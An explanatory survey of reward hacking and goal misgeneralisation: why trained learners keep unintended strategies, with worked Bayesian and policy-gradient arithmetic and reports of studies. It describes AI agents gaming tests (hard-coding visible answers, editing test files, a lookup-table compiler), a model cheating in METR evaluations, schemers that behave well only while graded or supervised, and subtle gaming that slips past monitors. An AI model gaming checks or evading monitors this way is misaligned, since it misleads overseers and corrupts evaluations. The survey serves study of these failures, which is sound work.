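# Why learners trained by reward or correction keep strategies their designers did not intend

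## Learning from reward and correction: the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, a person or a program scores the act, and a training procedure adjusts the machine to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Correction is a sparser form of the same process, in which somebody marks an act as wrong, with or without showing the right one. Both methods train the machine only on this feedback, not directly on the designer's goal, so it can learn a way of getting good feedback that the designer never wanted. The worry goes back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, quotes the warning and uses the problem's usual modern name, reward hacking.

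It is easy to see how a machine might stumble on such a trick. It is harder to explain why the machine keeps using the trick while it is still being marked, because several different mechanisms lead to that result.

### A coding assistant and its tests

A coding assistant writes a program for each programming problem it is given. An automated test suite runs the program on a few inputs, compares the outputs with the correct ones, and returns pass or fail. The designer wants the assistant to solve the problem, which is the intended strategy, I. The assistant could also use an unintended strategy, U, and write code that produces the right outputs only for the visible tests. For example, if the problem is to sort a list and the tests contain three lists, the program could store the three sorted lists.

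Real coding agents have these opportunities. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, puts an agent in a directory with the problem, a solution file, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can hard-code the answers, write a solution that reads them from the test file, or edit the script so that everything passes. To catch the first two, the benchmark holds back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the tests from "visible-test overfitting", which means shaping the program around visible inputs, expected strings or file names. In one example, an agent adapted the logic of Carbon, a date library, to the configuration in a visible test. Here, U means only visible-test overfitting, in which the assistant does not tamper with the tests.

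A *learner* is any system whose future behaviour changes with feedback on its past behaviour. *Feedback* is a signal the learner receives after it acts, either a judgement of right or wrong or a number, called a *reward*. The *grader* is whatever gives the feedback. Here it is the test suite, but it can also be a person or a model that imitates human judgements. A *strategy*, called a policy in the technical literature, is a rule that determines what the learner does in every situation, or how likely it is to take each action. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, represent a strategy as a function from the whole history of past actions and observations to the next action, possibly with some randomness.

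A strategy determines what the learner does in every situation, but feedback covers only the cases the grader checks, so two strategies can agree on every graded case and differ on the others. Suppose the assistant must write a function that takes ten binary digits and answers yes or no. There are 1,024 possible inputs. If the test suite checks 20 of them, the other 1,004 answers can be anything, so 2 to the power 1,004 different functions pass, and the designer wants only one of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this situation in neural networks generally. Two parameter settings of the same network can both perform well on the training data and differ on new data, and which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance factors such as its random starting point.

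The designer's intention is separate from the reward or correction the learner receives. Everitt and Hutter represent it as a "true utility function" over the courses the world might take, and define misalignment as the expected difference between that function and the one the agent pursues. Nobody can write down such a function for a useful piece of software, but a stricter grader can approximate it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four open models for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on the pass signal of a leaky evaluator, plus a small formatting reward, and uses a strict evaluator only for auditing. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) grade finished programs with visible tests that check features one at a time and held-out tests that combine the same features without adding any requirement. They measure reward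 hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. They acknowledge that a small gap proves little, since the held-out tests are also finite.

### Error, lack of skill and badly chosen goals

A learner can fail because it lacks skill or because it competently follows a strategy its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues showed both failures in an agent that had learned, in a simulated 3D world, to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, a bot always visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lacked the skill to cope, got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and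 lost points at every wrong sphere. Its skill lowered its score, since standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Random error differs from both because no other task explains it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make this distinction by comparing how probable the observed behaviour is under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. If the first probability is higher on average and the score is still low, the agent is competently doing the wrong thing. This test doesn't require the agent to have an internal goal. Shah and colleagues say the same of their own definition, but they also count a failure as one of capability if a little extra tuning would not get the agent to do the intended task.

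That last test is useful for ambiguous cases. On the SQL database task in SpecBench, agents often wrote a separate handler for each kind of query. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones, because the handlers could not share information when a query combined them. This could be U or just poor engineering. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, and the gap between visible and held-out scores on the SQL task fell from 35 percentage points to 9. The agents could evidently do much better once the visible tests covered combined features. On the C compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points, which looks more like a limit of skill. One experiment on a handful of tasks can't settle where the boundary between U and poor engineering lies, but it does show that the two explanations make different predictions.

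A badly chosen goal is a fault in the feedback. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then turns his daughter to gold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, where the goal is right but the learner acquires a different one that happened to fit the training cases. The two can occur together or separately. The agent among the spheres was given a correct goal throughout, and a coding assistant with a thin test suite may still solve its problems honestly.

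### Two hard cases

An ordinary thermostat does not learn, although it seems to satisfy the definition of learning. It switches the heating on, the room warms, and the higher reading makes it switch the heating off, so a signal produced by its past act has changed what it does next. But its rule, "heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21", stays the same, and the temperature is only an input to that rule. A thermostat that logs every manual override and rewrites its schedule to match does learn, and each override is a correction.

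The line between a strategy and the learning that changes it is less sharp than this suggests. If a strategy is a rule over entire histories, as Everitt and Hutter define it, one fixed rule can include any amount of learning, and the strategy never changes. So one has to specify which part of the system the feedback changes, such as a network's parameters, a heating schedule, or the probabilities a Bayesian assigns. The strategy is then whatever the system would do if that part stayed as it is now.

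A memorised answer table is a strategy, because it fixes a behaviour for every input, but it does not itself learn anything. SpecBench gives an example. Asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looks up its input and prints the stored output, so it is useless for most inputs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The learner here is the agent together with the search program around it, which used visible pass rates to decide which candidate to keep. No training took place, and no network parameter changed. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search kept the table because the compiler scored only 53% on the visible tests, although it scored 43% on the held-out ones.

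### Three senses of persistence

An unintended strategy persists if it stays in use, or comes back, although feedback continues. That covers three situations which call for different remedies.

A learner may keep a strategy because the feedback doesn't penalize it. The test suite scores U and I equally, or scores U higher, as it did with the answer table, so more feedback of the same kind doesn't help.

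A learner may keep a strategy even when another would score better with the grader. Suppose the designer adds tests that stored answers fail, so that returning stored answers now passes 60% of the time and writing an honest solution would pass every time. If the assistant has almost stopped writing honest solutions, the grader has almost none to reward, and the assistant may keep returning stored answers because they are still rewarded 60% of the time.

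A strategy can also disappear under correction and later return. The assistant stops hard-coding while a reviewer reads its code and starts again when the review ends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern but do not test it. They suggest that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes the grader rewards, leaving its underlying preferences unchanged.

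### Three update rules

How feedback changes a learner depends on the rule for updating its weights, and three rules matter most. For all three, let p(I) and p(U) be the weights on the two options before feedback, and p′(I) and p′(U) the weights after it. Initially, p(I) = 0.8 and p(U) = 0.2.

Bayes' rule changes beliefs. The options are hypotheses, each with a *prior* weight p(s) and a *likelihood* L(s), the probability it gave to what the learner then observed. The new weight, the *posterior*, is

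p′(s) = p(s) · L(s) / [p(I) · L(I) + p(U) · L(U)].

Suppose the assistant submits a program that certainly satisfies the visible tests and has an even chance of solving the problem, and the program passes. If the grader passes only real solutions (hypothesis I), a pass had probability 0.5. If the grader passes anything that satisfies the visible tests (hypothesis U), a pass had probability 1. So p′(U) = 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.33.

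The exponential-weights update changes behaviour. Now p(s) is the probability that the assistant uses strategy s, r(s) is the average reward of that strategy, and η is a step size:

p′(s) = p(s) · exp(η r(s)) / [p(I) · exp(η r(I)) + p(U) · exp(η r(U))].

Suppose honest solutions pass half the time because the problems are hard, and U always passes, so r(I) = 0.5 and r(U) = 1. With η = 1, p′(U) = 0.544 / (1.319 + 0.544) = 0.29.

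The softmax policy gradient gives each strategy a score θ(s) and turns the scores into probabilities, p(s) = exp(θ(s)) / [exp(θ(I)) + exp(θ(U))]. It then moves each score in the direction that raises the average reward, r̄ = p(I) · r(I) + p(U) · r(U):

θ′(s) = θ(s) + η · p(s) · (r(s) − r̄).

With the same rewards, r̄ is 0.6. The score of U rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the score of I falls by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and p′(U) becomes 0.23.

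From the same start, the weight on U thus goes to 0.33, 0.29 or 0.23, depending on the rule. The rules are similar, but what that similarity means depends on the learner. One difference is that the policy gradient multiplies each step by p(s), so the weight on a strategy that the learner seldom uses changes slowly, however well the strategy scores.

### What the learner sees

The last two calculations took r(I) and r(U) as known, but in practice a learner has to find them out by trying things. It samples attempts from its current strategy, the grader scores them, and the update uses those scores. Such data are *on-policy*, meaning that the learner's own behaviour produces them, so whatever it does not try gets no score. An assistant that makes a million attempts by U and none by I gets no scores for I.

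The learner can also change the world its data come from. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that chopping more was always better. As it improved, it felled every tree in most of its worlds and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. It could recover only because trees still grew back, very slowly, on bare ground. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

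In most training of neural networks, the model makes attempts, a separate program scores them, and an optimiser changes the network's parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The network need never receive this score, the reward, as an input. For this reason, the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater". It argues that an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish in a blue room has no more reason to start seeking reward than to start seeking blue walls, since the update strengthens whatever computation led to the act. The claim is limited to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of their environment. In other designs, the learner perceives reward. Everitt and Hutter's agents receive it as part of each observation, and the standard reinforcement learner among them is built to maximise its sum. But a learner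 can perceive reward without pursuing it, as with the agent among the spheres, which had its past reward as an input and kept following the wrong bot.

The essay acknowledges that it did not analyse models that have already learned from large amounts of text. Such models can know what a grader is before reinforcement begins. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The tendency to follow the grader over another authority grew from early checkpoints to late ones, while the tendency to follow one non-grader authority over another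 stayed small. This result comes from a single training run, but it shows that a learner may come to act on its beliefs about reward. A learner need not do so, and most of the mechanisms that make unintended strategies persist do not depend on it.

There are six of these mechanisms:

- The feedback may give U and I the same marks on every case the grader checks, so that further feedback never separates them.
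- The grader may score U above I, and further training then strengthens U.
- Reward may strengthen the strategy already in use so quickly that a better but rarer one hardly gets tried.
- A Bayesian learner may stop testing alternatives, quite reasonably by its own lights, once a test costs more than it expects to gain.
- A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth (a *misspecified model*) may grow ever more confident in a false one.
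- Correction may produce a *conditional strategy*, which behaves as the designer wishes where correction occurs and as before everywhere else.

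## Unintended strategies that the feedback cannot tell from the intended one

An unintended strategy can survive any amount of feedback if it earns the same marks as the intended one. The argument is short:

1. Feedback depends only on the behaviour that the grader checks.
2. I and U behave alike on every case that the grader checks.
3. So every mark is as probable under U as under I, and no amount of such feedback favours I over U.

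The tests check only what the coding assistant's program returns for the visible inputs. A real sorting function and a table of three stored lists return the same outputs for those inputs, so running the tests a thousand times gives no more reason to prefer one than running them once. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and includes a lemma that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

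The argument shows only that a learner may keep U. Since I and U get equal marks, something other than the feedback has to determine which one the learner keeps, such as the weight each had before training. The argument no longer holds if a designer adds cases on which I and U differ, or grades something besides behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest that tools for reading a network's internal computation might eventually make the second option possible, though they add that a model might learn to deceive the tools as well.

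### The argument in numbers

Suppose a designer doesn't know which strategy the assistant has learned, and puts a probability of 0.1 on I, 0.3 on U and 0.6 on strategies that fail the tests. The assistant passes. A pass had probability 1 under I and U and probability 0 under the failing strategies, so by Bayes' rule

p′(I) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 and p′(U) = 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

Every further pass multiplies both weights by 1. The feedback eliminated the failing strategies and raised I from 0.1 to 0.25, but it raised U by the same factor, so U is still three times as probable as I.

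Now add one list that the stored answers don't cover, and suppose the grader marks it correctly 95% of the time. A pass on this case has probability 0.95 under I and 0.05 under U. If the assistant passes,

p′(I) = (0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.86.

One noisy test on a case where the intended and unintended strategies behave differently gives more evidence about which one the learner has than a million perfect tests on cases where they behave the same. A second such pass would raise I to 0.99, and a fail on the first test would have lowered it to about 0.02.

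Exact ties between the unintended strategy U and the intended strategy I are probably rare, and a Bayesian learner with enough data can exploit a very small difference. If U fails one graded case in a hundred and I fails none, each passed case multiplies the ratio of U's probability to I's by 0.99. If U starts out three times as probable as I, the two are equally probable after about 110 passed cases, and after 1,000 the probability of U is below 1 in 5,000. Trained networks are much less sensitive to small differences than a Bayesian learner.

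### Agents that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards

The standard experiments are from 2021 and 2022. In one of them, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

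The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, and describes the agent as going to the place where the coin used to be. A further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the agent was heading right rather than to a particular place. The agent had two trained parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The same rewards had taught the actor "go right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

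In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so a good player was always short of keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The training reward did not fit the goal of collecting keys quite as well as the goal of opening chests, since keys earned nothing by themselves.

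Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where apples scored a point, monsters cost a point and shields destroyed monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When they ran it for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. It had scored for apples in training but never for shields, so its training did contain the information needed to distinguish collecting shields from scoring points. Another agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, had encountered levels without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

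Researchers also produced this failure without any reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks for each unknown value before answering. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When given "6 + 2", the model asked "What's 6?" The examples were equally consistent with "ask for whatever you don't know" and "always ask something first".

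Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Searching for the cases that differ

The obvious remedy is to include training cases where the two strategies lead to different behavior. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Some games need a larger share. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of such levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, in three grid games about a mouse. When the mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner, ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. When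 the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

They also prove that including a few levels where the two goals differ may not be enough to remove the wrong strategy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the goals differ on a share α of the training levels. A strategy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the best possible score. If α is no bigger than ε, training can stop at the wrong strategy.

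Their remedy is to let an adversary, a program that looks for levels with high *regret*, choose the training levels. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected score on a level and the best score anyone could get there. An agent with the wrong goal has no regret on levels where that goal agrees with the intended one, so the adversary should fill its training with levels where the two differ. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of levels, including mixes it never trained on.

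In practice, this partly worked. The simplest adversary stores high-regret levels and replays them, so it can't replay a kind of level it has never drawn. A more advanced adversary also edits stored levels. When the researchers gave it the true best score for each level, it prevented the failure in all three games as long as there were some differing levels, however rare. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The agent seldom scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary's estimate of the best score there was unreliable.

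For the coding assistant, the adversary would be a program that searches for inputs on which the submitted code fails. The adversary needs the right answer for every input it finds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume a reliable reward on the rare levels. This is easy for sorting, since anyone can check whether a list is in order, but checking a compiler takes another compiler that is already trusted.

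### Equal reward for different motives

Better tests don't help if two strategies produce the same code in training for different reasons. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems, one that does the task as its designers intended, and one that has a different goal but behaves well because it expects to be shut down otherwise. Both would get full marks throughout training.

The research organisation Geodesic published a toy model of this in July 2026. The learner has three "cognitive patterns", which can be read as motives, though formally each only specifies the probability of completing the task in training and the probability of completing it elsewhere. The ineffective pattern usually fails everywhere, and the aligned pattern usually succeeds everywhere. The misaligned pattern succeeds exactly as often as the aligned one in training but mostly fails elsewhere. The learner starts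 with most of its weight on the ineffective pattern, and a softmax policy gradient updates the weights.

In an invented example, an aligned pattern succeeds 90% of the time both in training and outside it, while a misaligned pattern succeeds 90% of the time in training and 10% outside. One learner starts with a weight of 0.8 on an ineffective pattern, 0.15 on the aligned one and 0.05 on the misaligned one. Another starts with 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. Training drives out the ineffective pattern in both. If training only preserves the ratio between the other two weights, the first learner ends with 0.75 on the aligned pattern and 0.25 on the misaligned one, and the second with 0.25 and 0.75. Both then succeed 90% of the time in training, and their training curves are identical throughout. Outside training, the first succeeds 70% of the time and the second 30%. The policy gradient widens this gap,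 because it favors whichever of two equally rewarded strategies started ahead.

Geodesic's simulations gave the same result. Three runs with different starting mixtures were indistinguishable in training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside it. Geodesic says that none of this proves that language models work this way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) reports a demonstration with real but deliberately constructed models, in which reward selected between two built-in characters that differed on questions outside the training set.

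The toy model's weak point is its assumption that a scheming motive and an honest one do exactly equally well in training. Geodesic mentions in a footnote that the scheming motive may do slightly worse, because a schemer will sometimes defect. If the grader catches those lapses, weight should drift towards the honest motive even from a small start, as with the strategy above that failed one case in a hundred. So a lot depends on how perfectly a misaligned system behaves while it is being graded.

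### The same output under different instructions

If feedback leaves the choice between two strategies open, a designer might be able to influence that choice by changing the instruction that accompanies the training examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the visible test. In the inoculated version they added an instruction asking for this, for example that the code should pass the given test and break on everything else. When tested without the instruction, the inoculated models hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same solutions without it. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before it had trained on any hacks.

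Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a cleaner example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure in training to change the model's general habits.

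Bayes' rule makes the idea precise, although nobody has shown that fine-tuning follows it here. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a model hard-codes answers whether or not it is told to, and a 0.9 chance that it does so only when told to. Suppose also that, without an instruction, a hard-coded answer has probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Seeing one such answer then raises the chance that the model has the general habit from 0.1 to 0.91. With an instruction to hard-code, the answer has probability 0.9 in both cases, so the chance stays at 0.1. Inoculation deliberately includes such an instruction in training so that hard-coded answers fit both habits equally well, in the hope that the model's earlier training will favor hard-coding only when told to.

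Wichers and colleagues also tried four instructions that had nothing to do with hacking, and those did much worse. This suggests that the method does more than change the prompt between training and testing, which might by itself tie the bad habit to the training prompt. The method is fragile, though. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction was to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the effect. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the suppressed behaviour afterwards.

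Both of these studies trained models to imitate examples. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, instead used reinforcement learning to test whether a model could be inoculated in advance, with no instruction during training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then rewarded it for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems, so that hacking was the way to pass. They measured broader misbehaviour in ten ways, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system.

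Models that learned to hack without any preparation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs, where higher is worse. Models given an inoculating instruction during training also learned to hack, but scored about as low as models that never had. The four runs on the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the runs without preparation. Yet every test of the model's beliefs indicated that the documents had worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate, and approved of its own hacked solutions.

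As a check, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 other documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already make. After the same reinforcement, that model gave many more consequentialist answers. They think documents can add a new association but can't easily undo one the model learned from its original training text, in this case between hacking and bad character. That seems plausible, but they tested one model on one set of problems, with a corpus that is tiny next to the original training text. The benefit of the instruction is also unsettled, since Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) tried it on other models and found no measurable effect.

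### Whether simplicity breaks the tie

One objection to this argument is that it proves too much, because vast numbers of functions always fit the data in machine learning, yet networks often generalise well. The usual explanation is that training favours simple functions, an idea a later section examines formally. In the earlier example of a function of ten binary digits, "yes if the number of ones is even" can be written in one line, while most of the functions that fit the data have no description much shorter than a list of their answers. If the intended function is the simple one, training that favours simple functions will find it.

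A preference for simpler strategies rules out most unintended ones, but it works only where the intended strategy is the simpler one. In the sorting problem, that depends on the tests, because a table of stored answers gets longer with every list it has to cover and a sorting function doesn't. The table may well be shorter than the function with three lists, but it is far longer with ten thousand. A large, varied test suite can therefore favour the sorting function even if some table would pass every test. For the C compiler that Zhao and colleagues described, however, the table of stored outputs was less than half as long as the genuine compiler.

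An unintended strategy is sometimes the intended one plus an exception, such as "sort correctly unless the list contains 7,919". The exception makes the strategy longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Other unintended strategies leave out part of the intended one. "Go right" leaves out looking for the coin, which was possible because the coin never moved in training. Anything else that never varies in training can be left out in the same way. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges someone's social life before the pandemic and learns to book restaurants instead of whatever that person prefers. In these cases, a preference for simplicity favours the unintended strategy.

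It is also hard to predict which rules will be simple for a given network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither "go to yellow things" nor "go to lines" is obviously the simpler rule, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. In contrast, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than colour for agents that learned to reach objects such as a red cross.

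Brown and Young also found that the order of training matters. They trained 108 agents on one goal object or on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object an agent would prefer in about 90% of the others. After training on a second goal, agents still preferred features of their first, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, the agents learned less about whatever was new in the second. The rule a network learns most easily therefore depends partly on what it has already learned. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history using a model with a few variables, though only for small mazes.

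A designer who can't predict the preference could try not to rely on it. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping many functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the functions disagree. But with enough functions, some will nearly always disagree, so the system will keep asking. Weighting the functions by plausibility would reduce the number of questions, but the weights would have to come from a prior, which may favour U.

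## Unintended strategies that the feedback rewards

A grader can also score the unintended strategy above the intended one. More training can't determine which strategy the learner uses when the two score equally, but here it makes the unintended strategy more common because the feedback rewards it more.

Suppose an assistant can solve 80% of its coding tasks honestly but can pass all of them by gaming the tests. Then r(I) = 0.8 and r(U) = 1. Under the exponential-weights rule with a step size of 1, each update multiplies the ratio of p(U) to p(I) by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. An assistant that games the tests 1% of the time at first would do so 50% of the time after 23 updates and 99% after 46. If its honest work later improves until it passes everything, the two strategies tie and U keeps the share it has gained.

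### Catching gaming often enough

A designer can try to make gaming unprofitable. Suppose a reviewer catches a fraction d of gamed solutions. A gamed solution that escapes earns 1. One that the reviewer catches earns nothing and costs the assistant a further c. The average reward for gaming is

(1 − d) · 1 − d · c = 1 − d(1 + c).

Honest work earns 0.8 on average, so it earns more than gaming only if d(1 + c) exceeds 0.2, where d is the share of gaming the reviewer catches and c is the penalty for being caught, as a multiple of the reward for a pass. The reviewer has to catch more than 20% of gaming if being caught only forfeits the reward (c = 0), and more than 10% if it also brings a penalty equal to that reward (c = 1).

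*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a model checked every submission that passed the tests, and any it classified as a successful hack received zero reward.

False alarms increase the share of gaming that the reviewer has to catch. If the reviewer wrongly flags a fraction f of the honest solutions that pass, honest work earns 0.8 − 0.8f(1 + c), and the reviewer has to catch more than 0.2/(1 + c) + 0.8f of the gaming. When f is 5%, the threshold is 24% for c = 0 and 14% for c = 1.

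These thresholds come from comparing an assistant that always games with one that never does, but an assistant can also choose task by task. On a task that it would solve honestly with probability q, gaming earns more reward on average than honest work when d(1 + c) is below 1 − q. If it can't solve the task at all, q is 0. Then, with c = 0, gaming earns the same as an honest failure even if the reviewer catches every case, and with c = 1 the reviewer has to catch more than half to make gaming worse than failing. This matters because models may game mainly when they are stuck. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally cheated on number puzzles when it couldn't find a correct solution.

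The detection rate can also fall during training. Suppose the assistant has a crude way of gaming that the reviewer catches 60% of the time and a subtle way caught 5% of the time. With c = 1, crude gaming earns −0.2 on average, honest work 0.8 and subtle gaming 0.9. Training then removes the crude gaming and favours subtle gaming over honest work, while the reviewer reports fewer catches. Similarly, *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) found, in coding tasks, that penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detects may lead models to develop misbehaviour that it misses.

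### How much a score can depend on catching cheats

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

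METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts its task suite. Counting cheating as failure is also flawed, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

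This was a test of a finished model, so it doesn't show how the model acquired the habit. It does show how much a grader that misses cheating could overrate a model. METR also worries that if future models show far fewer of these behaviours, they may have learned to evade detection, and it says an evaluation before release can't rule this out. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

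### Training on a faulty grader

Khalifa and colleagues set up an experiment similar to the coding assistant example. A model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it could edit both its solution file and the test file. The training reward depended on whether the tests passed, with a small bonus for formatting. A hidden score checked the arithmetic against the original problem.

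The researchers trained eight models directly in this way, and two learned to game the tests. The other six got better at solving the puzzles, even though gaming would have been rewarded. Most of these models seem to have tried gaming rarely or never, so the faulty grader had little of that behavior to reinforce.

Next, the researchers trained the models on 15,599 worked examples from o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They kept every example that passed the tests, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. Several models that had not previously learned to game the puzzles now did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, gamed 96% of the puzzles, while Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the Qwen model hardly gamed any puzzles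 and solved about 78% of them.

The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems, where some solutions hard-coded answers for the visible tests. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 3% to 38%. Another model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested penalties. In their puzzles, a program could catch all gaming by checking whether the model had altered a file, so d was 1. They reduced the reward for gamed solutions from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and each penalty cut gaming below 20%. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model that solves 78% of puzzles honestly gains 0.22 on average by gaming, less than the 0.25 that the smallest penalty took away. Increasing the penalty during the puzzle training also reduced the rate on the ordinary programming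 problems from 38% to 15%, although no penalty had applied there.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on small grid games described in text. Each game had an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game, a short path to the goal crosses a hazardous square, and crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Training raised the observed reward much more than the hidden score. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap. The largest model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, although the researchers stopped that run early because of its cost. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on observed reward and 10 on the hidden score.

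Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies, none of which removed the gap: giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and a bonus for randomness. They attribute this to poor exploration, with the models learning the short path before they found a safer one. That may explain why the models took the short path even under supervision. But when the supervisor is absent, the short path does earn more observed reward, so even perfect exploration would at best produce a model that behaves well only under supervision.

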